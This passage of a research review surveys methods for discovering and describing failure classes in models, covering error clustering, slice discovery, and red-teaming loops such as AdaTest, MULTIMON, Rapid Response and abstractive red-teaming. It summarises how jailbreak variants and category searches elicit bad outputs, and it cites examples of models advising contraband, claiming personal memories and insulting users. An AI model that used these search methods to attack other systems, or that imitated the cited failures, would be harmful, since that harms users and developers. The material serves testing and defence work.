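Five annotators, all computer science students, checked samples of ProbeLLM's output. They judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct and agreed with the automated judge every time. To test the clusters, Huang and colleagues showed them sets of five failures, four from one cluster and one from another, and asked them to pick out the one from the other cluster. The annotators succeeded 93.3% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They also rated the class descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness.

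These results are good evidence that the questions are sound and the clusters coherent, but much weaker evidence that the clusters represent errors. The annotators could pick out a chemistry question from four about databases without knowing why the target model failed. Huang and colleagues say they matched the intruder by "topic difficulty" where possible, but a better test would take all five failures from the same topic and vary only the error.

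Error-aware embeddings are a sensible answer to the objection, but nobody has yet shown how much they help. Huang and colleagues don't report the obvious test, which is to cluster the same failures with and without the error descriptions and see which version better separates different mistakes on the same subject. The question still makes up half of the text they embed, so the clusters could easily still reflect mainly topic. In their analysis of successive OpenAI models, a distinct cluster for GPT-5.2 is about hyperfine splitting, a topic in physical chemistry concerning how certain molecules respond to magnetic fields. The label doesn't indicate what the model gets wrong about it.

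### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

A language model can also sort the errors directly, without embeddings. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages. First, an analyst model receives a question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, identifies the first major error and gives it a short label. The model then processes the labels in batches, proposes categories, revises them with each new batch, and assigns every label to one of them. It can divide each category again in the same way.

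Topic has much less influence in the ErrorMap method, because the sorting stage uses only the labels and the instructions call for categories that name skills, not subjects. A mistake about anatomy, for instance, should count as a factual error. ErrorMap produced ErrorAtlas, a set of 17 categories, from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. The most common category, at 15.6% of failures, is omitting something the question required.

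This approach can group failures that clustering embeddings of the questions would not, such as two cases of omission. One model, asked for all the positive whole-number solutions of an equation, found three but gave only one in its final answer. Another, asked what a Parkinson's drug contains, named the active ingredient and described the drug's uses but left out the inactive ingredients. The method also separates different kinds of errors on questions about the same subject. On three benchmarks meant to test demanding reasoning or knowledge, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that about 44% of the errors were things like miscalculation, miscounting or omission, which have little to do with reasoning.

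The categories cover 95.2% of the failures, while ProbeLLM leaves a third to a half ungrouped. The higher coverage doesn't mean that the categories are better, because the analyst model has to choose the best match for each label, with "Other" as a last resort, so a loose fit still counts. To check the assignments, a second model chose between the assigned category and a random alternative, and picked the assigned one 92% of the time. This test is fairly easy because a random alternative will often be plainly wrong.

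Consistency is a harder test, and the results are mixed. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the analyst's instructions and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In a quarter of the pairs, the two labels described different errors. The rest mostly differed in wording or level of detail. Categories built from a larger sample with reworded instructions matched the original ones with 88% precision and recall. A smaller model given half the original sample recovered only 52% of the original categories and produced no equivalent for factual errors or miscounting. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also acknowledge that one mistake can fit several categories. For example, a model that misstates a molecule's function in the cell may lack a fact or may have confused two molecules.

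ErrorAtlas categories also have the opposite weakness to topic clusters. They describe what went wrong but not which inputs cause it, so nobody can tell whether a new prompt belongs under "computation error" until the model has answered it. To get a class of inputs, someone has to trace the errors back to the questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did some of this for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions, by comparing the errors in each subject. Factual errors were unexpectedly common in health, more common than in history. This finding links a type of error to a set of inputs, so a tester could check it with new health questions.

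## The view that failure classes are inputs with a high error rate

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues could see that factual errors were unusually common in health only because they could compare it with other subjects. In slice discovery, a failure class is by definition a slice of the data on which the model fails more often than elsewhere, so an analyst needs the successes as well as the failures.

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. Some models trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors insert as part of the treatment. These models often miss a collapsed lung when there is no drain, as in patients who have not yet been treated. As in the role-play example, a list of the missed cases alone would not establish this pattern.

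This view is less strict than clustering by error in one respect. The inputs in a slice must share a property and a raised error rate, but they need not share an error. A slice of Portuguese prompts could include both arithmetic errors and translation errors. This mix may not matter to a developer deciding where to collect more training data, but it matters a lot to one looking for a bug.

### The formal problem

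Eyuboglu and colleagues state the problem for classifiers, which are models that choose one label from a fixed set. Each example has an input X, a correct label Y and a marker Sⱼ for each slice j, equal to 1 if the example belongs to the slice and 0 if it doesn't. All of these follow one joint probability distribution. The model underperforms on slice j if

average performance where Sⱼ = 1 < (average performance where Sⱼ = 0) − ε

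Here ε is the smallest gap that matters for the application. The analyst has the model and a set of labelled examples, but not the markers. The task is to recover the hidden slices by finding membership functions, each of which takes an example and returns 1 or 0. The analyst succeeds if, for every true slice, there is a function whose members belong to that slice with a probability above some threshold β.

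This standard is lenient about coverage. A function that picked out a tenth of a slice and nothing outside it would pass, but a developer who relied on it would badly underestimate the problem. The formal statement also assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the model's training data, which is a serious difficulty for red-team prompts.

### Searching named features

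Slice discovery is easiest when the data come as a table with named features, such as age or country. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe a tool for such data called Slice Finder. It defines a slice as a combination of feature values, such as "country = Germany and sex = male", and compares the model's loss (a number that grows as predictions get worse) inside and outside the slice:

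effect size = √2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) ÷ √(variance inside + variance outside)

An effect size of 1 means the two groups differ by one standard deviation. Slice Finder also runs a significance test on each slice and corrects for the number of slices it tests.

Chung and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model's average loss was 0.35 overall, 0.41 for men, 0.22 for women and 0.56 for people with doctorates. The effect sizes were 0.28 for men and 0.33 for doctorates, both small by the usual rule of thumb.

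The program starts with slices defined by one feature and adds conditions only to those that don't already qualify. It ranks qualifying slices by fewest conditions, then by size, then by effect size, so users see broad and readable slices first. As a baseline, Chung and colleagues also grouped the examples with k-means. The large clusters had an average effect size close to zero, and the model did better on some clusters than on the rest of the data. This is fairly direct evidence that grouping similar inputs does not necessarily reveal a model's weak spots, at least when the grouping ignores the errors.

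Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that Slice Finder can hide the most interesting slices. Once a broad slice qualifies, the program never looks for a much worse one inside it. Their own tool, SliceLine, gives every slice a score:

score = α × (slice error rate ÷ overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (total examples ÷ slice size − 1)

The first term grows with the slice's error rate, and the second penalizes small slices. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The full dataset always scores 0, so SliceLine reports only slices that score above 0. By default, slices must also contain at least 32 examples or 1% of the data, whichever is larger.

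SliceLine is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices, while Slice Finder is not. It doesn't need to check every combination of conditions, because adding a condition to a slice can only remove examples, so the slice's size and total error can't rise. If a slice is too small, SliceLine can skip every narrower slice inside it. On a dataset of 192 million advertising records, it searched combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes.

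### A small example by hand

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 everyday requests in two languages and four formats, and counts the wrong answers. The numbers here are invented.

| | Plain text | List | Letter | Table | All formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 of 100 = 10% | 10 of 100 = 10% | 10 of 100 = 10% | 24 of 300 = 8% | 54 of 600 = 9% |
| Portuguese | 10 of 120 = 8.3% | 10 of 120 = 8.3% | 10 of 120 = 8.3% | 16 of 40 = 40% | 46 of 400 = 11.5% |
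| Both | 20 of 220 = 9.1% | 20 of 220 = 9.1% | 20 of 220 = 9.1% | 40 of 340 = 11.8% | 100 of 1,000 = 10% |

The model gets 40% of Portuguese tables wrong, compared with 10% of requests overall. Neither Portuguese nor tables looks like much of a problem on its own, since the error rate is 11.5% for all Portuguese requests and 11.8% for all tables. Those rates stay close to the overall rate because Portuguese tables make up only a tenth of the Portuguese requests and about an eighth of the tables.

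Both tools would find the combination. Counting each wrong answer as a loss of 1 and each right answer as 0, and setting α to 0.95 as Sagadeeva and Boehm do in most of their experiments, gives these values:

| Slice | Error rate | Effect size | SliceLine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 11.5% | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Tables | 11.8% | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Portuguese tables | 40% | 0.78 | 1.65 |

The result depends heavily on α. At α = 0.5, the score for Portuguese tables falls to −10.5 because the slice is so small, and SliceLine would report nothing. The slice gets a positive score only when α is above about 0.89. No value of α is correct, because the choice depends on how much the user cares about rare but severe weaknesses.

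This example has only 14 possible slices: two languages, four formats and eight combinations of language and format. With ten features of four values each, there would be almost 9.8 million. Some small slices would then have high error rates by chance, which is why the correction for multiple tests matters.

A combination can also have a high error rate because of just one of its features. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions that required looking up codes in linked tables. It failed on 72.5% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and also identified the project indirectly. Their figures imply that it also failed on 57.5% of the long-chain questions that named the project directly. With short chains, it failed on only 7.5%, so most of the weakness comes from the length of the chain.

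Slice Finder's preference for broad slices would work well here because it would favour "long chains" over any combination. SliceLine, which Repantis and colleagues ran on the same results, returned slices with two and three conditions and error rates of 88% and 95%. Someone who read only those descriptions could think that every condition mattered. In the Portuguese example, a broad slice would mislead. Neither broad nor narrow slices are better in general, so it makes sense to check the error rates of neighbouring cells before describing a slice.

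### Searching embeddings

Images and free text rarely come with useful named features. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) instead searches an embedding, the numbers in the classifier's own final hidden layer. The program places a sphere in this space, giving examples a weight of 1 at the centre, falling to 0 at the edge. It moves and resizes the sphere to maximize the weighted average loss. A minimum total weight, usually 2% of the dataset for images and 5% for other data, stops the sphere from shrinking onto a few examples with very high loss.

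One test used a model that labels Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The first region the program found consisted of Spanish reviews, which the model consistently labelled negative because its training data were in English. But almost all of the individual reviews with the highest loss simply had the wrong rating, such as a complaint that a CD was a waste of money, filed with four or five stars. This is a good argument for looking at regions instead of the worst single failures. In red teaming too, the most extreme cases in a log may be mistakes by the judge.

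The method works only if the classifier's hidden layer places related examples near one another. If the model doesn't use a property, examples that share it may lie far apart. d'Eon and colleagues acknowledge that the method could therefore miss an important problem when the model is biased.

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues developed, uses a separate embedding model. For photographs this is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts so that an image and its description lie close together. Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of overlapping groups and adjusts the groups until they fit the data as well as possible. The quantity it maximises is

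Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(slice j) × P(zᵢ | slice j) × P(yᵢ | slice j)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | slice j)^γ

The outer sum runs over the examples and the inner sum over the slices. Example i has embedding zᵢ, correct label yᵢ and predicted label ŷᵢ. P(slice j) is the share of the data in slice j. A slice fits well if its members have similar embeddings, the same correct label and the same predicted label. If most members of a slice have the correct label "no bird" and the predicted label "bird", the slice is a group of false alarms of one kind.

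The weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. At γ = 0, Domino ignores errors and groups examples only by content. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10. If 90% of a slice's members received a certain prediction, another example with that prediction gets a factor of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If only half did, the factor is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. So a high γ strongly favours slices in which the model behaves uniformly, even if their members have less in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ if the slices seem incoherent and raising it if the model isn't doing badly on them.

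The formula treats errors and correct answers alike, though, so a group of sky photographs that the model rightly labels "no bird" fits it as well as a group of false alarms does. Domino therefore fits 25 slices and returns those in which the predictions differ most from the correct labels.

To name a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of the slice's members and subtracts the average embedding for the slice's most common class, which would otherwise dominate the name. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the result. For one set of photographs, the candidates were "a photo of ..." completed with each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. The name can be no better than the best candidate, and it describes what is distinctive about the images, which may not be what causes the model's errors.

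### How many planted slices Domino found

Nobody knows all the weak slices of a real model, so Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings with planted slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. To plant a slice, they made a subclass rare in the training data, made the label correlate with another attribute (as collapsed lungs do with chest drains), or gave a subclass many wrong labels. They then trained a model on each dataset and kept the setting if the model did clearly worse on the planted slice.

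Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In the photograph settings, its top-ranked name for a slice was right 35% to 41% of the time, depending on how the slice had been planted.

As a guide to real use, the 36% figure could be too low, because Domino may have found real weaknesses that nobody had planted and that the benchmark therefore counted as misses. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also simulated models whose other errors were random. The figure could also be too high, because the benchmark scores only the best match among all the slices a method returns, so false slices don't lower the score. An analyst who receives five slices has to work out which are real. Even so, a method that misses almost two thirds of the benchmark's slices is a poor basis for concluding that a model has no further weaknesses.

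In the study, the classifier's own hidden layer, which Spotlight relies on, did nearly 15 points worse on photographs than general-purpose embeddings. Where the planted weakness was a correlation, simply sorting the examples by correct and predicted label beat Domino's mixture model.

### From classifiers to language models

A chatbot doesn't choose from a fixed set of labels, and its prompts have no columns for language or topic. One solution is to add the columns. In *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024) have a language model sort a dataset by any criterion a user writes down. A red teamer who suspects that a model often gets legal questions in Portuguese wrong can then measure its error rate on them, if the sorting is accurate.

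*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for slices without a prior suspicion about where the model fails. A language model describes the capability that each question in a benchmark tests, and the program computes an embedding of each description. It then uses k-means to split the questions into groups, and keeps splitting each group until it reaches single questions. A language model names each group from the names of its parts. The program then calculates the target model's accuracy at every branch of the resulting tree of capabilities. On a mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

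To list a model's weaknesses, EvalTree starts at the top of its tree and tests whether accuracy at each branch is significantly below a threshold that the user sets. It reports a branch only if all of its sufficiently large sub-branches are also below the threshold. If a model is weak at algebra overall but good at basic arithmetic operations, Slice Finder would stop at "algebra", while EvalTree looks further down and may find that the weakness is in abstract algebra.

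EvalTree groups the questions before it looks at the results. Kour and colleagues found that this order can hide a small weak spot in a large group, but a tree reduces the problem because the program can examine smaller and smaller groups. Each question has only one place in the tree, however, so a question that belongs to two overlapping slices can be placed in only one of them. EvalTree also has the language model leave a question's specific content out of its description, so a weakness that depends on a particular language or format could be hard to find.

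The evidence for EvalTree is better than for most such methods, because Zeng and colleagues tested the weaknesses on questions they had not used to find them. Accuracy was lower on these weaknesses than on those found by two other methods. One was TextDiff, in which a language model compares samples of failures and successes and suggests what the tested model is bad at. Zeng and colleagues also used the weaknesses to generate training data. Training on this data raised accuracy on the mathematics benchmark 2.5 times as much as training on data generated from a general description of the subject.

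One of their findings shows how a judge can create a slice. In Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of requests about sensitive subjects. Many of the requests were toxic, and GPT-4 ranked low because voters tended to prefer models that complied over models that refused, not because it lacked ability.

*PROMPT2BOX* (2026) represents prompts as boxes instead of points, so that the box for a general request can contain the boxes for more specific ones. For GPT-4, boxes beat a random baseline by 18.0% on a measure of how consistent scores are among neighbouring prompts, while ordinary embeddings beat it by 6.2%. Ordinary embeddings did better than boxes for Falcon-40B. *CASPER* (2026) gives slices a new use, which is deciding which tests to run first after a change to a system built on a language model.

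Repantis and colleagues give a reason to be cautious about slices found in small benchmarks. They ran SliceLine on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to 150 multi-step questions and 115 questions about documents. It found groups with error rates of 55% to 57% in the first set, compared with 44% overall, and 85% to 93% in the second, compared with 51% overall. But none of the 48 individual question properties they tested, such as length, passed their checks. SliceLine's groups could still be real, because the checks covered only individual properties and, with so few questions, would usually have missed a difference of 15 percentage points.

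### When the data are red-team prompts

A slice discovery program like SliceLine could search some red-team data directly. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), for example, each prompt has a risk category, an attack style and a persona, and the researchers compare successful prompts with unsuccessful ones. But Chung and colleagues treat the examples inside and outside a slice as samples of all the inputs the model might receive, including future ones, and red-team prompts are not such a sample.

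This changes the meaning of "worse than average", since the average is now over attacks. Suppose a model fails on 30% of a red team's medical prompts and 50% of the team's other prompts. Medicine would count as a strength under slice discovery. Yet the same model might fail on 2% of ordinary users' medical questions and 0.1% of their other questions.

Differences in testing effort can also create slices. Suppose a model fails on 10% of attempts for every topic. On most topics the testers try each request once, but on weapons they try up to five rewordings and record only whether any worked. If the attempts are independent, the recorded failure rate for weapons will be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A slice discovery program would report weapons as a severe weakness, although the model is no worse on that topic. Recording every attempt would correct the error here, but not if the testers had also become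 better at writing weapons prompts.

Automated search has similar effects. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a program that attacked Llama-3-70B under two settings. Its successful requests formed 14 clusters under the subtler setting. Under the more aggressive one, they formed 24 and concentrated more on medicine and health. The model was the same in both cases, so at least part of the apparent pattern of weaknesses came from the search.

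If a log contains only attacks and the right response to each is to refuse, it also cannot show where the model refuses harmless requests. In Domino's formula, the term for the correct label would then be the same for every example, so it would not help separate the examples into groups. Testers can fix this by adding harmless prompts that resemble the attacks.

Finally, red-team categories are often tiny. *SIR* (2026) tested 50 attack cases in seven categories against agents that operate computers. Service disruption had the highest success rate against all three models, at 100%, 75% and 75%. But three categories, including this one, had only two to four cases each, so a single different outcome would have moved their rates by 25 to 50 percentage points. SliceLine's default minimum of 32 examples would have excluded all three.

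## The view that a failure class is a description that produces new failures

A red team with only two cases in a category can often find more by describing what the two have in common. A person or a language model can then write fifty new inputs that fit the description, and the team can test them on the target model. On this view, a class description is worth having if the new inputs also make the model fail.

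On this view, a description should make predictions. Clustering and slice discovery mostly describe data that testers already have, but new inputs can distinguish between descriptions that fit the same failures, as in the Portuguese recipes example. A developer who can produce new failures on demand can also check whether a fix works on prompts that weren't used to develop it.

The methods based on this view follow roughly the same loop:

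1. Collect some failures.
2. Write a description that covers them.
3. Generate fresh inputs from the description.
4. Run the inputs through the target model and measure the failure rate.
5. Revise the description and repeat.

The invented model gets 40% of Portuguese tables wrong and about 8% of other Portuguese requests. A tester who starts with the description "requests in Portuguese" might have a language model write 100 of them, of which 25 ask for a table. About 16 of the 100 will fail. If the tester narrows the description to "requests in Portuguese for a table", about 40 in 100 will fail. With "requests in Portuguese for a letter", only about 8 in 100 will fail, so the tester knows to try a different description.

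### AdaTest

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes AdaTest, an early version of the loop in which a person reviews tests in each round. A test is an input plus an expectation about the output. For example, a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral, should not label "I am a racial minority" as negative. The user groups related tests under a topic. AdaTest gives GPT-3 about seven tests from the topic, and GPT-3 writes between 25 and 150 more. AdaTest then runs these through the target model and ranks the most likely failures first. The user reads the top few and adds the valid ones to the topic, and GPT-3 works from the enlarged topic in the next round.

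Successive rounds tend to get closer to failure. One user started with "This is not good", which a commercial classifier gave no chance of being positive. The classifier's confidence in "positive" rose to 0.28 for a suggestion about pizza that wasn't "any good", 0.6 for one about Thai escargot, and 0.94 for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

Ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an older template-based tool. Twenty-four people with no technical background tested a toxicity filter and found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with an interface that showed the filter's verdict as they typed.

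These are large gains for finding bugs, but AdaTest doesn't measure how often a topic fails. Users see only the suggestions most likely to fail and keep the ones that do, so a topic with many saved failures could have a true failure rate of 50% or 1%.

AdaTest's second loop repairs the model, and its results show why a description needs retesting. When Ribeiro and Lundberg retrained a classifier on neutral statements about immigration that it had marked as negative, it began to label strongly worded statements as neutral too, including "I oppose the muslim ban". Another round of generated tests exposed the new error, and they trained on those tests as well. For two kinds of classifier, new failures became hard to find after about three or four rounds on average. Models retrained on template data often started failing on other topics, and models given only the first round of AdaTest data tended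 to as well. Models retrained through the full loop rarely did, which suggests that the repetition matters.

### MULTIMON

The next step was to write the descriptions down and measure how well they worked. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) did this with a system called MULTIMON. Its main target was CLIP's text encoder, which many image generators used to turn prompts into embeddings.

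MULTIMON finds its first failures by looking for what Tong and colleagues call "erroneous agreement". If two sentences mean different things but have nearly the same CLIP embedding, an image generator that relies on CLIP will probably get at least one of them wrong. The program can therefore find failures without generating any images. It compares all pairs of sentences in a collection and discards those whose embeddings from a second model are also similar. From the rest, it keeps the 150 pairs with the most similar CLIP embeddings.

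GPT-4 then reads the 150 pairs and lists general types of failure. One is that CLIP may not distinguish quantities such as "a few" and "many", so it may encode "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" similarly. GPT-4 then writes 82 new pairs from the description of each type. A new pair counts as a success for MULTIMON if its CLIP similarity is above 0.88. At that level, people found that about 65% of pairs led to a wrong image.

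GPT-4 produced 14 descriptions from two collections of sentences. Seven succeeded on more than 85% of new pairs, including negation at 100%. Three succeeded on fewer than half, and the description about homonyms (words with several meanings) succeeded on only 1.2%. GPT-4's own new examples did not support the pattern it had described, but a method that stops after naming its clusters would have kept that description.

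Two comparisons strengthen the case. In the first, Tong and colleagues generated 100 pairs with MULTIMON and 100 with a version that wrote its descriptions from random pairs of sentences. Two of them labelled the resulting images without knowing which system each came from. At least one image was wrong for 80% of the MULTIMON pairs and about 20% of the others. In the second, they asked GPT-4 to name CLIP's weaknesses without showing it any failures. It named only two of the 14, and new pairs written from those two succeeded 29.3% of the time on average. So most of the useful information came from the observed failures rather than GPT-4's existing knowledge of embedding models.

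### Rapid Response

Generated failures can also train a defence. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one successful jailbreak of each of several known types. A language model summarised how each example worked and wrote many variants in the same style, and the researchers trained a classifier to block them. New attacks of the same types succeeded 99.6% less often on average, and altered versions of those types 93.6% less often, with little increase in refusals of harmless prompts.

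Much of the improvement came from the variants. The average attack success rate was 12% after training on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, compared with about 1.3% when the training data included the most variants. This supports, within limits, Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument that a defence can learn a class from a few examples. The "unfamiliar" attacks were new versions of known types, so the experiment doesn't show that the defence would stop an entirely new type. Peng and colleagues add that the approach depends on developers noticing new jailbreaks quickly and may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could do serious damage.

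Attack generators have advanced since then. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one that learned by playing against the models it was testing and had some success against all of them.

### Abstractive red-teaming

The most complete version of the loop so far is the method in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which searches over the class descriptions themselves. The researchers call these descriptions categories and write them in plain sentences, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." They were looking for bad behaviour that ordinary users might run into. They argue that fixed test sets are too small to catch rare failures, while programs that optimise single prompts find strings that no real user would type.

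A failure here is a violation of one of 12 principles that the researchers drew from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The principles include "The assistant should not be sexist" and a ban on implying that the assistant has a body. The method uses four purpose-trained models, all built from the same small open model.

The *category generator* writes descriptions similar to those that fit real queries. To train it, the researchers collected 1.4 million queries from public datasets, mostly of conversations with chatbots. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote ten attributes for each query, such as its topic, tone and format. Groups of one to four attributes served as example categories.

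Conversely, the *query generator* takes a category and writes a query that belongs to it, in the style of the real queries.

The *reward model* scores how badly a response violates a principle. It learned from pairs of examples in which GPT-4.1 mini had picked the worse one. Its scores are meant to satisfy

probability that A is judged worse than B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A gap of 3 points therefore means a 95% chance that the judge would rate A worse. The scores are not failure rates, and scores for different principles can't be compared because each principle has its own reward model.

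The *filter* scores how innocent a query is. If a query asks too openly for bad behaviour, the program gives it the minimum reward no matter what the target model answers.

To score a category, the program draws 16 queries from the query generator, sends each to the target model and averages the rewards:

category score = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₆) ÷ 16

### Two ways to search for categories

Category-Level RL trains the category generator by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earned a high reward. The generator writes categories in groups of two, and the program compares their rewards. If one earns 4 and the other 1, the first gets an advantage of +3 and the second −3. The update to the generator's parameters is proportional to

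advantage × gradient of log P(category)

so the first category becomes more probable and the second less. Only the category generator changes. The query generator stays as it was, which is meant to stop the search from drifting towards strange wordings. During training, a category's reward is the worst of its 16 responses, because Rahn and colleagues found that this led to categories with higher averages than training on the average itself.

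Query-Category Iteration searches for failures without any training. It keeps a pool of the five worst query-response pairs found so far, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet defines a new category by writing five attributes that the queries share. The program then draws 240 more queries: 40 from random categories, 40 from the full set of five attributes, and 40 each from random selections of one, two, three and four attributes. It adds the responses to the pool, keeps the worst five, and has Claude write a new description. Fifteen of these searches run in parallel.

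Sampling with some attributes missing is a sensible way to remove irrelevant ones from a description. Suppose the pool contains Portuguese recipe tables. If the program also tries Portuguese tables on other subjects and the answers are equally bad, those examples will enter the pool and "recipe" will no longer be a shared attribute. With only five examples in the pool, though, an irrelevant attribute could easily remain by chance.

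### What the searches found

Rahn and colleagues compared both methods with random sampling, which draws categories from the untrained category generator and keeps the best. Each method could send 102,400 queries to the target model, enough for random sampling to try 6,400 categories. The table gives the best category's score, averaged over three runs.

| Target model and principle | Random sampling | Category-Level RL | Query-Category Iteration |
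|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |

Both methods beat random sampling on all 12 principles for Llama, and on the four principles tested on GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma and Qwen. Category-Level RL usually ended with the higher score, while Query-Category Iteration found good categories with fewer queries. The study's other three models, all versions of Claude, appear only in examples of what the search found.

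Many of the examples are odd enough that a tester would be unlikely to think of them. When users asked GPT-4.1 mini for a list of prison survival items, it often recommended contraband such as improvised blades. Claude Sonnet 4 described childhood memories as its own when asked in Chinese for a chatty essay about the Spring Festival.

For a few categories, the researchers also measured a failure rate. One category, tested on Claude 3.5 Haiku, had four attributes: the query is in Russian, asks for the disadvantages of Paris, requires them to be based on tourists' experiences, and specifies a number of points. GPT-4.1 mini judged that 29.2% of the answers asserted that migrants were a problem.

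The researchers then changed one attribute at a time, such as replacing Russian with Ukrainian or French, or Paris with Rome or Tokyo. All 20 changes they tried lowered the rate. This is much better evidence than the 29.2% alone because it compares the class with its close neighbours. It suggests that a description such as "questions about the drawbacks of a city" would be too broad. In their summary, Rahn and colleagues suspect that such combinations arise from "chunky post-training", a proposed cause that belongs with the causal view of failure classes.

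A class this narrow can still matter in a large deployment. The expected number of failures is the number of queries, times the share that belong to the class, times the failure rate within the class. If one in a million queries matched the Paris description, 100 million queries would include about 100 matches and produce about 29 bad answers. The method estimates only the failure rate.

### The failure rate depends on who writes the inputs

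The main weakness of the generative view is that a description doesn't determine which members of the class to test. A person or program has to choose and write them, and a different writer may get a very different failure rate.

Tong and colleagues have the clearest evidence. They gave three language models the same descriptions, all written by GPT-4, and asked each model to write new pairs. The table shows the share of pairs that CLIP confused.

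| Description | Written by GPT-4 | Written by Claude | Written by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Temporal differences | 96.2% | 97.0% | 4.2% |
| Quantifiers | 98.7% | 65.8% | 0.0% |
| Absence or presence | 91.5% | 90.2% | 11.4% |
| Homonyms | 1.2% | 51.1% | 0.0% |

A tester who had only GPT-3.5 would have thrown out the description about quantifiers, which was one of the best when GPT-4 wrote the pairs. Tong and colleagues reply that better language models follow descriptions more faithfully, so MULTIMON's measured rates may be too low. That probably explains most of GPT-3.5's results. It doesn't explain the results for homonyms. GPT-4 wrote that description, yet its pairs almost never confused CLIP, while Claude's did half the time.

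The failure rate also depends on the subject matter. When Tong and colleagues told GPT-4 to write pairs about self-driving cars, the rate for absence or presence fell from 91.5% to 51.2%. For pairs about the game Pokémon Go, the rate for differences in attributes such as colour and size rose from 35.3% to 92.0%. A class has no single failure rate until someone decides how often each kind of member should appear. Likewise, in the invented Portuguese example, the rate was 16% when the writer made a quarter of the requests tables, but 11.5% in the original data, where only a tenth were tables.

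Some writers produce class members that are too easy for the model. CheckList's templates found error rates of 4% and 0% for a commercial sentiment classifier on two topics where AdaTest's users found many failures. The classifier labelled "I really liked this place" correctly but labelled "I really like this place" as neutral, and a template is unlikely to contain both versions unless its author already suspects the problem. AdaTest searches for failures, so its results don't prove that the true error rates were high, but they show that a 0% error rate on a template is weak evidence that a class is safe.

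The bias can also run the other way. MULTIMON asks GPT-4 for pairs that a model that has trouble with negation "might encode similarly", rather than for typical pairs that differ by a negation. A rate of 100% therefore means that GPT-4 can reliably write pairs that CLIP confuses, which is a weaker claim than that CLIP confuses every pair that differs by a negation.

Human writers have similar trouble when they write on behalf of other people. In the AdaTest study of the toxicity filter, conservative and progressive participants wrote political statements they would consider appropriate to post, first for one side and then for the other. Additional raters from each side then judged whether they could imagine posting the statements themselves. Statements by people who shared the raters' politics passed about twice as often as statements by people pretending to. The same problem could affect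 *PersonaTeaming*, which gives an automated prompt writer different personas to widen the range of its attacks. In tests, the personas led to more successful attacks without a loss of variety, but varied prompts may still be caricatures of the people they are supposed to represent.

One way around the problem is to find members of the class instead of writing them. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that takes a description and uses CLIP to retrieve matching pictures from a huge public collection. The pictures are real, but which ones the tester sees depends on how CLIP scores matches. A developer could similarly search usage logs for matching prompts, if the class is common enough to appear there.

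Rahn and colleagues train the query generator on real queries. This should make its prompts more natural than those of a general-purpose chatbot, but the prompts don't always fit the category description. One category for Llama calls for advertisements that reflect the social attitudes of the early 20th century. Of the three sample queries they print for it, one asks for a tweet and the other two concern the 1950s. Failures on those queries would be weak evidence about the category as written. A quick check would be to have people read a sample of the generated queries and count how many fit the description.

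### Descriptions that ask for the failure

A search that rewards high failure rates can easily succeed by finding descriptions that request the bad behaviour. In the search for abusive answers from GPT-4.1 mini, the best category from Category-Level RL combined an instruction to be rude and aggressive with strong profanity in Spanish and more than ten other attributes. It scored 9.1, and the model swore at the user. Few developers would be surprised that a model can insult a user who asks for it in such detail.

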